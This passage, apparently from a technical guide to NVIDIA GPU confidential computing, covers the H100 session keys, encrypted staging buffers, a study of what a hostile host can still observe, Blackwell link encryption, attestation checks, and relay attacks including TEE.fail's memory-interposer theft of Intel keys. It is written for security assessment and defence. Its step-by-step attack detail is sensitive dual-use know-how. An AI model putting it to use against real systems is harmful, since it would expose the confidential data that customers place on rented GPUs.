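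Gu and colleagues list the derived keys for an H100 with eight logical copy engines. An HMAC key in the table is a secret the driver uses to sign a message so that SEC2 can detect changes to it.

| Engine | What the keys protect | How the number arises | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies | One per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Small memory transfers | One per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | One for each of two fault types | 2 |
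| SEC2 | Submission of work | Encryption and HMAC, for user and kernel mode | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to erase memory | Encryption and HMAC | 2 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 modes | 32 |
| **Total** | | | **44** |

The GSP and SEC2 have six keys each and the copy engines have 32, for a total of 44, which Gu and colleagues also give in their conference slides. Earlier driver versions signed erase commands with SEC2's ordinary kernel-mode HMAC key, so the total would have been 42 if nothing else differed. The newer encryption key for erase commands exists, but the driver doesn't use it.

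The keys are split between user and kernel mode, as the driver is. The kernel-mode driver holds all the keys and gives the user-mode ones to the part of CUDA that runs inside ordinary programs. All channels on the same copy engine share its keys, even if they belong to different programs. So although the keys protect the virtual machine from the host, an assessor should not count on them to separate programs within it.

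### What control of each processor would give an attacker

An attacker who controlled the GSP could use its six keys to read and forge the driver's commands, the replies, small memory transfers and fault reports. If the attacker controlled it during the handshake, they would also have the master secret and could compute the other 38 keys. It isn't public whether the GSP erases that secret once the session is running. The attacker might not need the keys, because the GSP has access to the GPU's memory.

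SEC2's keys matter more for controlling work than for reading data. An attacker in SEC2 could decrypt what the driver sends there, run commands that the driver never signed, or skip an erasure and report it as complete. SEC2 also sets up the channels that the unified-memory driver later uses to launch work, so an attacker present during setup could tamper with those channels too.

The copy engines carry the data sets, model weights, compiled programs and results that the customer most wants to hide. An attacker who stole one of the 32 keys could decrypt and forge traffic for one engine, in one direction and one mode. An attacker who controlled an engine would have all four of its keys, and could copy protected memory out in encrypted form, as the hardware requires, then decrypt it.

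A host might also record encrypted traffic and wait for a key to leak. If the two sides choose fresh secrets for each handshake, as they are meant to under SPDM, a host that later steals the GPU's identity key still could not decrypt old recordings, because that key only signs the exchange. A leaked master secret would let the host decrypt only the session it came from.

### Staging buffers, encryption and counters

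The bounce buffers, which Gu and colleagues call staging buffers, are in shared memory that the host can also read, so the sender has to encrypt or sign everything important before putting it there.

Outsiders disagree about who manages these buffers. Verma and Drean (2026) give the example of SWIOTLB, the Linux kernel's general-purpose staging area, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, a post from Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI inference. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, checked whether GPU traffic uses SWIOTLB on a B200 system. The kernel's tracing hook for SWIOTLB fired for disk and network traffic but never for the GPU, so NVIDIA's driver evidently manages its own buffers. The CPU does its share of the encryption in software, through the OpenSSL library,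 so the customer has to trust OpenSSL too.

NVIDIA encrypts bulk transfers with AES-GCM and a 256-bit key. AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key and the whole message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Nertney and Mandakolathur call the tag a digital signature, but unlike NVIDIA's firmware signatures, it relies on a shared key, so either side can create a valid tag.

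Each message also needs a different initialisation vector (IV), a 96-bit number that AES-GCM mixes with the key. From the two, AES-GCM generates a stream of bits and combines it with the data by exclusive-or (⊕), which flips each data bit wherever the stream has a 1. If the sender used the same key and IV for messages *P*₁ and *P*₂, the stream would cancel out of their encrypted forms *C*₁ and *C*₂:

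*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

If two messages were encrypted with the same key and IV, the host could learn a lot about them, especially if it could guess one message. NVIDIA's software therefore increments the IV after every message and replaces the key before the IVs run out.

The same counter stops replay. Suppose the sender encrypts a command with counter value 7, and the host records it. The receiver decrypts it with its own counter, also at 7, and moves on to 8. If the host resends the recording when the receiver has reached 12, the receiver tries to decrypt it with 12 and the tag doesn't match. This works because the receiver ignores any IV sent with the message. It should also expose messages that the host drops or reorders, since the counters then disagree.

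Channels may share a copy-engine key, but each keeps its own pair of counters, one per direction. Two channels with the same key must never use the same IV, or the host could cancel out the keystream as described above. The driver therefore has to choose IVs that cannot overlap. Gu and colleagues do not explain how it does this, but a reviewer can look for the answer in the open kernel-mode driver.

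### From protected films to protected computation

The compute protected region grew out of a feature for playing films. A GPU that shows a copy-protected film has to keep the decrypted frames in its memory, and the film's owner doesn't want other software to copy them. NVIDIA GPUs put the frames in a "video protected region". An engine that reads from this region triggers a fault if it tries to write anywhere else, except for a secured display engine, which can send the picture to a screen.

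NVIDIA's engineers first adapted this idea for Ampere. With new firmware, the A100 could set up a protected area. Only SEC2 could write data out of it, and it encrypted the data first. This kept the customer's data secret but not their code, and it did not protect the integrity of either. NVIDIA named it Ampere Protected Memory to distinguish it from full confidential computing, and Microsoft offered it in the A100 preview. The team asked for the missing hardware features late in Hopper's design and got them into the H100.

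On Hopper, the GPU closes off most of its memory when it boots in confidential mode and leaves the small remainder open to other devices. One firewall blocks the CPU from reaching the closed region over PCIe, and another blocks other GPUs from reaching it over NVLink. The copy engines can write outside the region because their hardware encrypts the data on the way.

NVIDIA relies on the firewalls to protect the plaintext inside the region, and on the memory being in the same package as the GPU, where common tools such as interposers can't reach it. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed in confidential mode. This is only weak evidence that the memory is unencrypted, since CPUs encrypt their memory without losing much speed.

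The packaging argument may not hold for every product. NVIDIA also offers confidential computing on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose GDDR7 memory chips are separate components on the circuit board. An attacker could reach their connections without opening the GPU's package. A buyer worried about physical access may want to ask NVIDIA whether that card encrypts its memory.

The host has routes into a GPU besides the main bus. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode limits the baseboard management controller to basic information about the card's health and disables JTAG, a standard debugging connection for chips.

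### How the IBM and Ohio State study worked

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested how well these protections work. They used a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, and assigned a single H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They ran two such virtual machines, with NVIDIA drivers from the 550 and 570 series.

The team added logging code to the two open-source drivers, for kernel mode and unified memory. It observed the closed CUDA software by swapping in a modified OpenSSL library that recorded each cryptographic call. It also wrote small CUDA programs, including one that deliberately caused memory faults, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor as a hostile host would. The team then compared these observations with NVIDIA's patents to work out what the GPU's closed firmware did in response.

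This method gives good evidence about what the drivers send and what the host can see, but only indirect evidence about the firmware, and none about Blackwell or several GPUs working together.

### The register firewall

A host normally controls a GPU through BAR0, a window in the computer's address space onto the GPU's registers. In confidential mode, a feature called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of them. NVIDIA does not publish a description of the registers, so Gu and colleagues could not check them one by one and instead read the whole window.

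The window on an H100 is 16 MB (16,777,216 bytes), so a full scan at four bytes per read takes 4,194,304 reads. The team ran the scan with confidential mode off and on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |

In their slides, Gu and colleagues say that the decoupler hides 99.78% of the control registers. That figure is the share of reads that returned zero, but most of the window returned only error codes even with the protection off. A fairer comparison counts the non-zero values, which fell from roughly 333,000 with the protection off to 1,042 with it on. The decoupler therefore hid about 99.7% of them, which is close to the original figure.

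The scan can't distinguish a hidden register from one that doesn't exist or happens to contain zero, since any of them can return zero. The program also only read from the window. A register that returns zero could in principle still accept writes, which could do more harm than reads. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the 1,042 exposed fields do and why the host needs them.

### What the host can still see on six data paths

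The study found that data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU by six routes. The table separates what the team observed from what an attacker might do with it.

| Data path | Confirmed | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Payloads encrypted; queue data readable | Repeating, reordering or dropping commands |
| Small memory transfers | Contents encrypted; large transfers take longer | Working out the size of a transfer |
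| Memory faults | Reports encrypted; a position pointer readable | Counting faults |
| Unified memory | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals readable; later work encrypted | Pointing SEC2 at a different command buffer |
| Memory erasure | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected | Faking a completion signal |
| CUDA | The closed driver obtains keys and calls OpenSSL | Unknown |

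**Commands to the GSP** had the clearest leak. The team decoded 1,588 command types and confirmed that the driver encrypts each command's contents. But the headers are in plaintext, including sequence numbers, the number of pieces in a message, and pointers to the next items to read and write.

The host can find these headers easily. They are listed in a table of 129 addresses, the first of which is the table's own, so the host only has to check the start of each 4,096-byte page of memory for a number that equals the page's address. It can then follow every command as it passes. Gu and colleagues say that when a command takes up more than one piece, the number of pieces reveals its type with high accuracy.

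They also warn that the host could repeat, reorder or skip commands by changing the pointers, but they do not report trying it. If the GSP checks each command against its own counter, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe for NVIDIA's encrypted channels in general, a misplaced command would fail authentication. The attack would then only interrupt the work, which a host can do anyway. An experiment on an H100 could settle this, because the attacker needs only control of the host.

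The timing of **small memory transfers** can reveal roughly how large they are. The team logged 4,394 transfers over the life of a virtual machine, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of the command outweighed the time spent moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. A host could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but the contents would stay secret. The team measured these times in the virtual machine's driver, and a host watching the shared queues would probably get a noisier signal.

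In confidential mode, NVIDIA deliberately makes CUDA's fine-grained event timers unreliable, as Asad and Grunseid note. This doesn't stop a host from timing the commands from outside. Gu and colleagues recommend making every command take the same time or adding random delays.

**Unified memory** starts from a single SEC2 channel, which sets up 16 pairs of protected channels. The first channel's pointers are in shared memory, unencrypted and unsigned, so a host could direct SEC2 to a buffer the host controls. SEC2 checks the signature on the commands, however, and should reject the ones in that buffer. The 16 pairs keep their pointers in the protected region, where the host cannot reach them.

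**Memory erasure** is less well protected. The driver splits a large erasure into chunks, and SEC2 signals when each one is done. SEC2 cannot encrypt, so the host can read and change these signals. A false signal could lead the driver to reuse memory that still contains old data. The harm would probably stay inside the customer's virtual machine, since the host cannot read the protected region and a reset wipes it before the next customer arrives. It could still matter to a customer who runs programs for several clients in one virtual machine.

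**CUDA** carries most of the data that customers care about, but it is the part the study could establish least about. Gu and colleagues saw the closed user-mode driver fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They describe their account of how the driver protects data sets, programs and launch settings as reasoned speculation.

While copying 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the CPU, Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function, which together processed 8.44 GiB. Practically all the bulk data must have crossed the bus encrypted. They tested only this direction and did not examine the smaller structures that specify which program the GPU runs.

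None of the six results involved recovering a customer's data or successfully changing a computation. The confirmed leaks reveal when the driver sends commands, how many pieces the commands have, and when the driver erases memory. Many customers can tolerate this, but it matters more when the pattern of work is itself sensitive, for example if it reveals which model is running. The study did not test whether it does.

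Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but neither their paper nor their slides record a reply. The separate keys for erasing memory show NVIDIA has changed this part of the design between driver versions. Gu and colleagues suggest the unused encryption key may mean NVIDIA plans to encrypt the erase commands too. A customer should ask NVIDIA which of the findings apply to the driver version it intends to run.

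### What Blackwell changes

Blackwell's main addition is encryption between GPUs. A large model may need eight GPUs, which exchange partial results over NVLink and through switch chips called NVSwitches. On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs and four switches in a server to one virtual machine. This mode encrypts data on the PCIe bus but not on NVLink, so someone who could tap the NVLink connections would see the data in plaintext.

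According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. The software took longer to arrive, and the August release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list only single-GPU confidential computing for Blackwell. By July 2026, the HGX B200 and B300 server platforms supported up to eight GPUs with encrypted links, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

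Encrypting the links between GPUs seems to slow transfers only slightly. Verma and Drean found that large transfers between GPUs kept 89% of their normal speed in Blackwell's confidential mode. They kept 94% in Hopper's, which doesn't encrypt the links, so most of the slowdown on Blackwell probably comes from something other than encryption.

Several customers can also use confidential computing on one Blackwell server. On a B300 system, Yin and Wang ran two virtual machines at the same time with two GPUs each, and each virtual machine detected only its own pair. In a two-GPU virtual machine, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s.

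This arrangement makes the customer newly dependent on the operator, whose host runs Fabric Manager, a program that sets up the switches and decides which GPUs they connect. The customer can check the GPUs and the state of the links, but cannot verify Fabric Manager or the routes it has programmed. Link encryption should limit the damage from a wrong route, as long as each GPU agrees keys only with the right partners. How the GPUs do this is hard to check, and a user in the forum thread could not find any public documentation of the feature. The link keys are in addition to the H100's 44 keys, which cover traffic between one GPU and its virtual machine.

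Traffic between the CPU and GPU has changed less. Yin and Wang found staging buffers still in use on Blackwell in 2026, and measured transfers into a B300 at 11 GB/s in confidential mode against 55 GB/s without it. The effect on whole workloads varies. NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for one large language model with tuned software, while Yin and Wang measured 13% to 27% on several others with standard settings. They traced most of the loss to communication between the CPU and GPU.

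The planned replacement for staging buffers combines two standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a virtual machine verify a device and then give it access to the machine's private memory. Blackwell has the hardware, but the CPU, firmware, drivers and any PCIe switch must support the standards too. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first parts of the kernel's support. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's release notes for the 590 driver still listed only staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell.

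Direct access could remove many of the leaks in the study, because the driver could keep its queues and completion signals in private memory and the hardware would encrypt them on the bus. It would also give the GPU more power over the virtual machine. Compromised GPU firmware could read any private memory that the virtual machine has opened to the GPU, whereas with staging buffers it can read only what the driver sends it.

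## How to verify a GPU's attestation report

Before sending any data over the encrypted channel, the customer should check the GPU's attestation report, its signed list of firmware and settings hashes.

### The identity key and the attestation key

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses. It also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

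The GPU does not sign reports with this key. According to Gu and colleagues, it mixes its fused secret with measurements (hashes) of certain firmware and derives a second key pair, the attestation key:

*attestation key* = *f*(*fused secret*, *firmware measurements*)

Gu and colleagues do not specify *f*. If it is an ordinary key derivation function, the chip gets the same key at every boot until the measured firmware changes, after which it gets an unrelated key. Altered firmware therefore cannot obtain the original firmware's key, as long as the GPU blocks access to the fused secret before the altered firmware starts.

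The GPU uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. Three more certificates connect the GPU to NVIDIA's root authority:

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU, with its identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's authority for the GPU model | Driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's root authority | Driver |
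| Root | Itself | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

The attestation certificate also contains a firmware fingerprint called the FWID. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the results a verifier can return, lists a check that this fingerprint matches the one in the report.

An attacker who used a flaw in old firmware to steal its attestation key could sign any list of hashes, but the certificate would still contain the old firmware's fingerprint. The documented check might not catch the forgery, because the attacker could copy that fingerprint into the report. An assessor should ask NVIDIA whether the verifier also compares the fingerprint with those of the firmware versions it accepts. A stolen identity key would be worse, since the thief could certify attestation keys for any firmware.

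### The procedure

NVIDIA's tools automate the following steps:

1. The customer generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it with the request. The GPU includes the nonce in the signed report, so a host cannot answer with an old recording.
2. The verifier (the program that does the checking) fetches the report and the five certificates.
3. It replaces the root certificate with a copy it already has. A compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a chain to match.
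4. It checks the signatures up the chain, starting from the device identity certificate, and asks NVIDIA's revocation service about each certificate.
5. It checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate, and compares the nonce and the firmware fingerprint.
6. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and fetches the reference manifest for each from NVIDIA. A manifest is a signed list of the hashes that a genuine version should produce.
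7. It checks the manifests' own certificates and signatures, again with a local copy of the root.
8. It compares the report's 64 measurement records with the values in the manifests.
9. If everything matches, the customer's software can switch the GPU to its "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

Each record has a hash, its size and a code for the type of measurement. A manifest can allow several values for the same record. The verifier also checks that the driver and VBIOS manifests do not both define the same record, because an overlap would make it unclear which value applies.

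The revocation service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The verifier sends it a separate nonce so that nobody can replay a "good" response from before a revocation. NVIDIA can also revoke the certificate of a driver or VBIOS manifest. That version is then no longer usable and the customer has to switch to another, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. NVIDIA can therefore make an old version fail attestation even on GPUs that would still boot it. Customers may also want to set their own minimum versions, which a later section covers.

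A customer should check some individual results as well as the overall verdict. For example, *secboot* shows whether secure boot is on, and *dbgstat* shows whether the GPU's debugging facilities are enabled. NVIDIA's list has no result named after the confidential mode itself. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of an H100 on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, used software in the virtual machine to check separately that the mode was on and that the GPU was not in its development mode.

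The "ready" state is weaker evidence. CENSUS found that the GPU would not run workloads until the virtual machine had set this state, but that the attestation report did not include it. Because software in the virtual machine sets the state, requiring it keeps a customer from forgetting the check but does not stop a compromised virtual machine from skipping the check.

After verification, NVIDIA's tools compare the results with the customer's policy file, which lists the results the customer requires. A GPU can pass verification and still fail this comparison. In the NVIDIA forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a user's H100 passed every measurement check but failed the policy check over one result, *x-nv-gpu-vbios-index-conflict*. NVIDIA's documentation lists a similar result under a name that ends in "no-conflict", so the policy check may have failed only because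 the policy file and the tool used different names.

### Local or remote verification

The customer can use NVIDIA's local verifier to compare the measurements or leave the comparison to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that with the remote service, software on the customer's side collects the evidence, and NVIDIA's server fetches the manifests, makes the comparison and returns a signed result.

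| Task | Local verifier | Remote service |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence from the GPU | Customer's software | Customer's software |
| Supply the reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Say which certificates are revoked | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Compare the records | Customer's software | NVIDIA's server |
| Sign the result | No outside party | NVIDIA |

NVIDIA recommends the remote option and titles its documentation for it *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The company discourages customers from running the local verifier in production except through its software development kit.

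The label is justified in one respect. If the local verifier runs inside the virtual machine being checked, a compromised virtual machine could print a passing result. It could not forge NVIDIA's signature on a result from the remote service, and the customer can check that signature on another computer. But a customer can get the same protection by sending the evidence to a trusted computer and running the comparison there, without having to trust NVIDIA's server or the key that signs its results.

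A customer who uses local verification still depends on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the manifest and revocation services as components of the local option too. According to a reply in the forum thread, the local verifier is normally meant for "airgapped" sites, which have no outside network connection. Such a site could store the manifests, but a stored revocation answer would contain an old nonce and fail the freshness check. If the site turned that check off, whoever managed the stored answers could hide a revocation. NVIDIA's *Advanced Documentation* lists a third option, "customer-managed attestation", which such a site should ask about.

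### Example: one record does not match

lripoll96, in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, describes an H100 in a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud, with an Intel CPU that uses TDX. After reboots, some started by the user and some by Google, attestation kept failing because record 9 did not match. Only a full stop and start of the virtual machine solved the problem. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the same failure as a known issue that Google and NVIDIA are working to fix.

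Suppose record 9 doesn't match but every other check passes. The valid signature and nonce show that a GPU with a genuine attestation key produced the report in response to this request, and that nobody altered it in transit. The mismatch shows that some firmware or setting differs from every value NVIDIA allows for that record. It doesn't show how big the difference is, because changing one bit alters a hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole program.

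The user also can't easily find out what record 9 measures, because NVIDIA's GPU manifests name each record only "Measurement" and a number. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* does explain what the records contain for another product, the ConnectX-8 network card. For example, record 2 is a hash of the firmware on one of the card's processors, and record 3 is a hash of the equipment maker's configuration.

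NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists wrong settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of a mismatch. A repair may also cause one. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, which changes the measurements. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the new values, so attestation fails even though nobody has compromised the GPU.

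The restart can test this explanation. Fuses cannot change back, so if the same GPU passes after a full stop and start with the same driver, a memory repair was not the cause. Something temporary, such as a setting that survived the reboot, is more likely. However, a cloud company may start the virtual machine on different hardware, in which case a pass is not evidence about the first GPU. The user should therefore check that the unique device identifier is the same in both sets of results.

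The user should not send confidential data to the GPU until it passes verification. If it fails, NVIDIA advises resetting the device, reloading the driver and trying again. If it still fails, NVIDIA advises the user to stop using the device and tell the machine's owner. In confidential computing, the owner may be the attacker, so the user should also save the report and send it to NVIDIA.

Telling the verifier to ignore record 9 because its failure is a known issue would be risky. An operator could then change whatever the record measures, and the customer couldn't tell that change from the usual fault.

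### What a pass proves

NVIDIA describes the result of attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. This is a fair summary, as long as nobody has stolen the keys. The result shows the customer that a real GPU started with firmware and settings NVIDIA has approved, and that the GPU answered this particular request.

A GPU can pass verification even if its firmware has flaws. If NVIDIA publishes a release with a serious bug, the release's hash still matches its manifest, and the GPU passes until NVIDIA revokes the manifest or the customer rejects the version. Exploiting the bug after the GPU has measured its firmware would probably not change the hashes, because they describe the code as it was loaded.

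The word "driver" in the manifests is also misleading. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user compiled and loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel driver and found that the GPU still passed. Someone explained in reply that the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the GPU firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could leak the session keys, so the customer has to check the driver through the CPU's attestation of the virtual machine.

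NVIDIA says that attestation provides "independent confirmation". It is independent of the cloud company, but not of NVIDIA. NVIDIA installs the identity key, certifies it, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. If NVIDIA signed malicious firmware, by mistake or under pressure from a government, it could publish a matching manifest, and any verifier that takes its reference values from NVIDIA would accept the firmware, even if someone else runs the verifier. Customers can at least keep old manifests to check later whether NVIDIA has changed the accepted values for a version.

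### Linking the GPU's report to the virtual machine

The customer also needs a reason to believe that the CPU's evidence and the GPU's belong together. CENSUS built a way to link them on Google Cloud, because Intel's combined service did not yet work there:

1. The customer sends a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine.
2. The program creates a new key pair and a certificate for it.
3. The program obtains a signed statement from the CPU, called a quote, that contains the nonce, a hash of the certificate and measurements of the virtual machine's software.
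4. The customer verifies the quote and compares the measurements with known good values.
5. The customer opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server uses the certificate from the quote.
6. The program attests the GPU through NVIDIA's remote service and sends back the signed result.
7. The customer checks the result and uploads the workload over the same connection.

The quote shows that the certificate came from a virtual machine with the expected software. The customer then relies on that software to query the GPU attached to that virtual machine. In CENSUS's version, the program also generates the nonce for the GPU, so the customer relies on it to make sure the report is fresh.

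The link can be trusted only as far as the CPU's attestation can. CENSUS could reproduce some of the virtual machine's measurements but had to trust the others. Google does not publish the source code of the virtual machine's start-up firmware, and CENSUS found no way to rebuild Intel's TDX module to check its hash. CENSUS also argues that Intel could re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain, because Intel can derive the private key needed to do so.

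Intel (2026) now documents a combined check of the CPU and GPU that supports the H100 and B200, so the customer doesn't have to build the sequence above.

### Relay attacks and TEE.fail

In a relay attack, a dishonest machine passes the customer's challenge to a genuine machine and returns the genuine machine's answer as its own. For a GPU, it works like this:

1. The customer sends a nonce to a machine that the attacker controls.
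2. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine GPU somewhere else.
3. That GPU signs a report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker sends the report to the customer, whose verifier accepts it.
5. The customer sends confidential data to the attacker's machine.

The nonce does not prevent this, since the report is fresh. Putting a hash of the connection's key into the nonce would not be enough either. The GPU signs whatever nonce its driver supplies, so anyone who controls a virtual machine with a confidential GPU could obtain a report with the right value. The usual defence is the CPU's quote, which should show that the customer is connected to software that can be trusted to query only its own GPU.

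*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) showed how to defeat that defence. The researchers, mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, first released the attack in October 2025. They built an interposer for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The device sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic.

Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. An observer can't decrypt the data directly but can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues used this to steal a key with which an Intel CPU proves its identity. The key belongs to a signature scheme called ECDSA, in which a signature on a message hash *z* is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*) with

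*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key, *n* is a public number and *k* is a secret random number that the signer uses only once. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*

Intel's software processes *k* a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to look up an entry in a table in memory. The team compiled a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries and matched the ones the software used against it, which revealed *k*. They recovered the key from a single signature, on a machine that was fully up to date by Intel's standards.

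With this key, the team could forge a TDX quote for an unprotected virtual machine. It then attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in confidential virtual machines, and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as its own. Two dstack applications, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

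The researchers exploited the fact that NVIDIA's report does not identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU, as Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. They did not break the GPU or steal an NVIDIA key. "We don't even own a GPU to begin with," they wrote on their website, and an attacker could apparently rent one.

On a recent AMD processor, the team extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL library inside a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, but its summary does not describe forging AMD's attestation. An AMD-based server may therefore be less exposed to this relay, though attackers can still observe its memory in the same way.

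### NVIDIA's position and the proposed remedies

NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, "reduce the risk to GPUs for this style of attack". It promised more details once the research was published. Physical controls help because the attacker has to install the interposer, but TDX adds little against an attacker who has already extracted the key its quotes depend on.

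Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for the same reason. This leaves a gap in NVIDIA's threat model, because it includes interposers on the CPU's memory bus and the CPU makers do not promise to resist them.

A full repair would need new CPU hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic. Intel's older SGX protection for consumer chips resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Software can make attacks harder by adding a changing counter to each block of data before the CPU encrypts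 it, so that the ciphertext does not repeat, but the programmer would have to do this for all sensitive data.

Other remedies try to establish where the machine is or who is responsible for it. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific CPUs known to be in one. Several blockchain services have begun to adopt these measures. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related solution in which an organisation endorses its machines, whichever maker's technology they use.

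A customer could add GPUs to a list of approved CPUs, since NVIDIA's attestation results include a unique identifier for each device. This would stop an attacker from using a report from an unlisted GPU, but a dishonest operator who owns a listed GPU could still present its report while running the customer's work on another, unprotected machine.

All these measures require some trust in the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. They can still be worthwhile, because a large cloud company with guarded buildings and strict access rules is much less likely to attack than an anonymous host. But as Goodin notes, a government could order even a reputable company to carry out the attack.

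### The same problem in attested TLS

Relay attacks can also affect the connection between the customer and the virtual machine. Most customers connect over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In ordinary TLS, the server proves its identity with a certificate. "Attested TLS" adds evidence from the CPU's attestation, and some versions send this evidence instead of a certificate.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that such protocols do not verify which server the customer has reached. An attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a protected virtual machine. This may do little harm if all those servers are secure, but if an attacker has compromised just one of them, perhaps with an interposer, every customer's connection is at risk.

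*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the body that standardises TLS, tests seven ways of tying the evidence to a TLS connection during its opening handshake, including adding the customer's nonce, the server's public key or both to the evidence. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, and finds that none of the seven prevents relay attacks.

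An attacker can relay nonces and public keys because they are not secret. But the customer's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the genuine server have different shared secrets. If the evidence contained a value derived from the shared secret of the customer's connection, evidence from another connection would not match. Sardar and colleagues therefore recommend that developers request the evidence after the handshake, when both sides have the keys that will protect the data.

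The threat model assumes a powerful attacker who has learned the short-lived private key that the genuine virtual machine uses for TLS, for example through a leak or a faulty random number generator. Controlling the network alone is not enough, but the attack does not need physical access. The main vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Vendors have taken the attack seriously. In September 2026, one affected vendor, Privasys, switched to performing attestation after the TLS handshake.

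Sardar and colleagues consider two other implementations still vulnerable: Edgeless Systems' Contrast and one from Meta. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the latter as WhatsApp's Private Processing. Meta told Goodin in 2025 that this kind of WhatsApp deployment had protections against attackers who use TEE.fail to impersonate its servers, but it did not dispute that such attackers could extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

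A third proposal, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), leaves ordinary TLS servers unchanged. The customer's computer starts the handshake but holds back its final message and all application data while the server provides evidence that its half of the key exchange came from inside the protected virtual machine. The computer releases the data if the evidence passes and discards the data if it fails.

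A customer who sends prompts or training data to a rented GPU should ask the provider which of these methods it uses and whether it checks the server's identity as well as its software. Better TLS protocols can prevent an attacker from presenting a genuine CPU's evidence as their own, but the checks on where the machine is and who runs it are still necessary because these protocols cannot detect a quote forged with a stolen Intel key.

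## What NVIDIA has published and how it tests the closed firmware

Attestation can confirm that a GPU runs NVIDIA-approved firmware, but not whether that firmware is secure. To judge that, someone has to read the source code, test the chip or rely on NVIDIA's account of its own work.

### What outsiders can obtain

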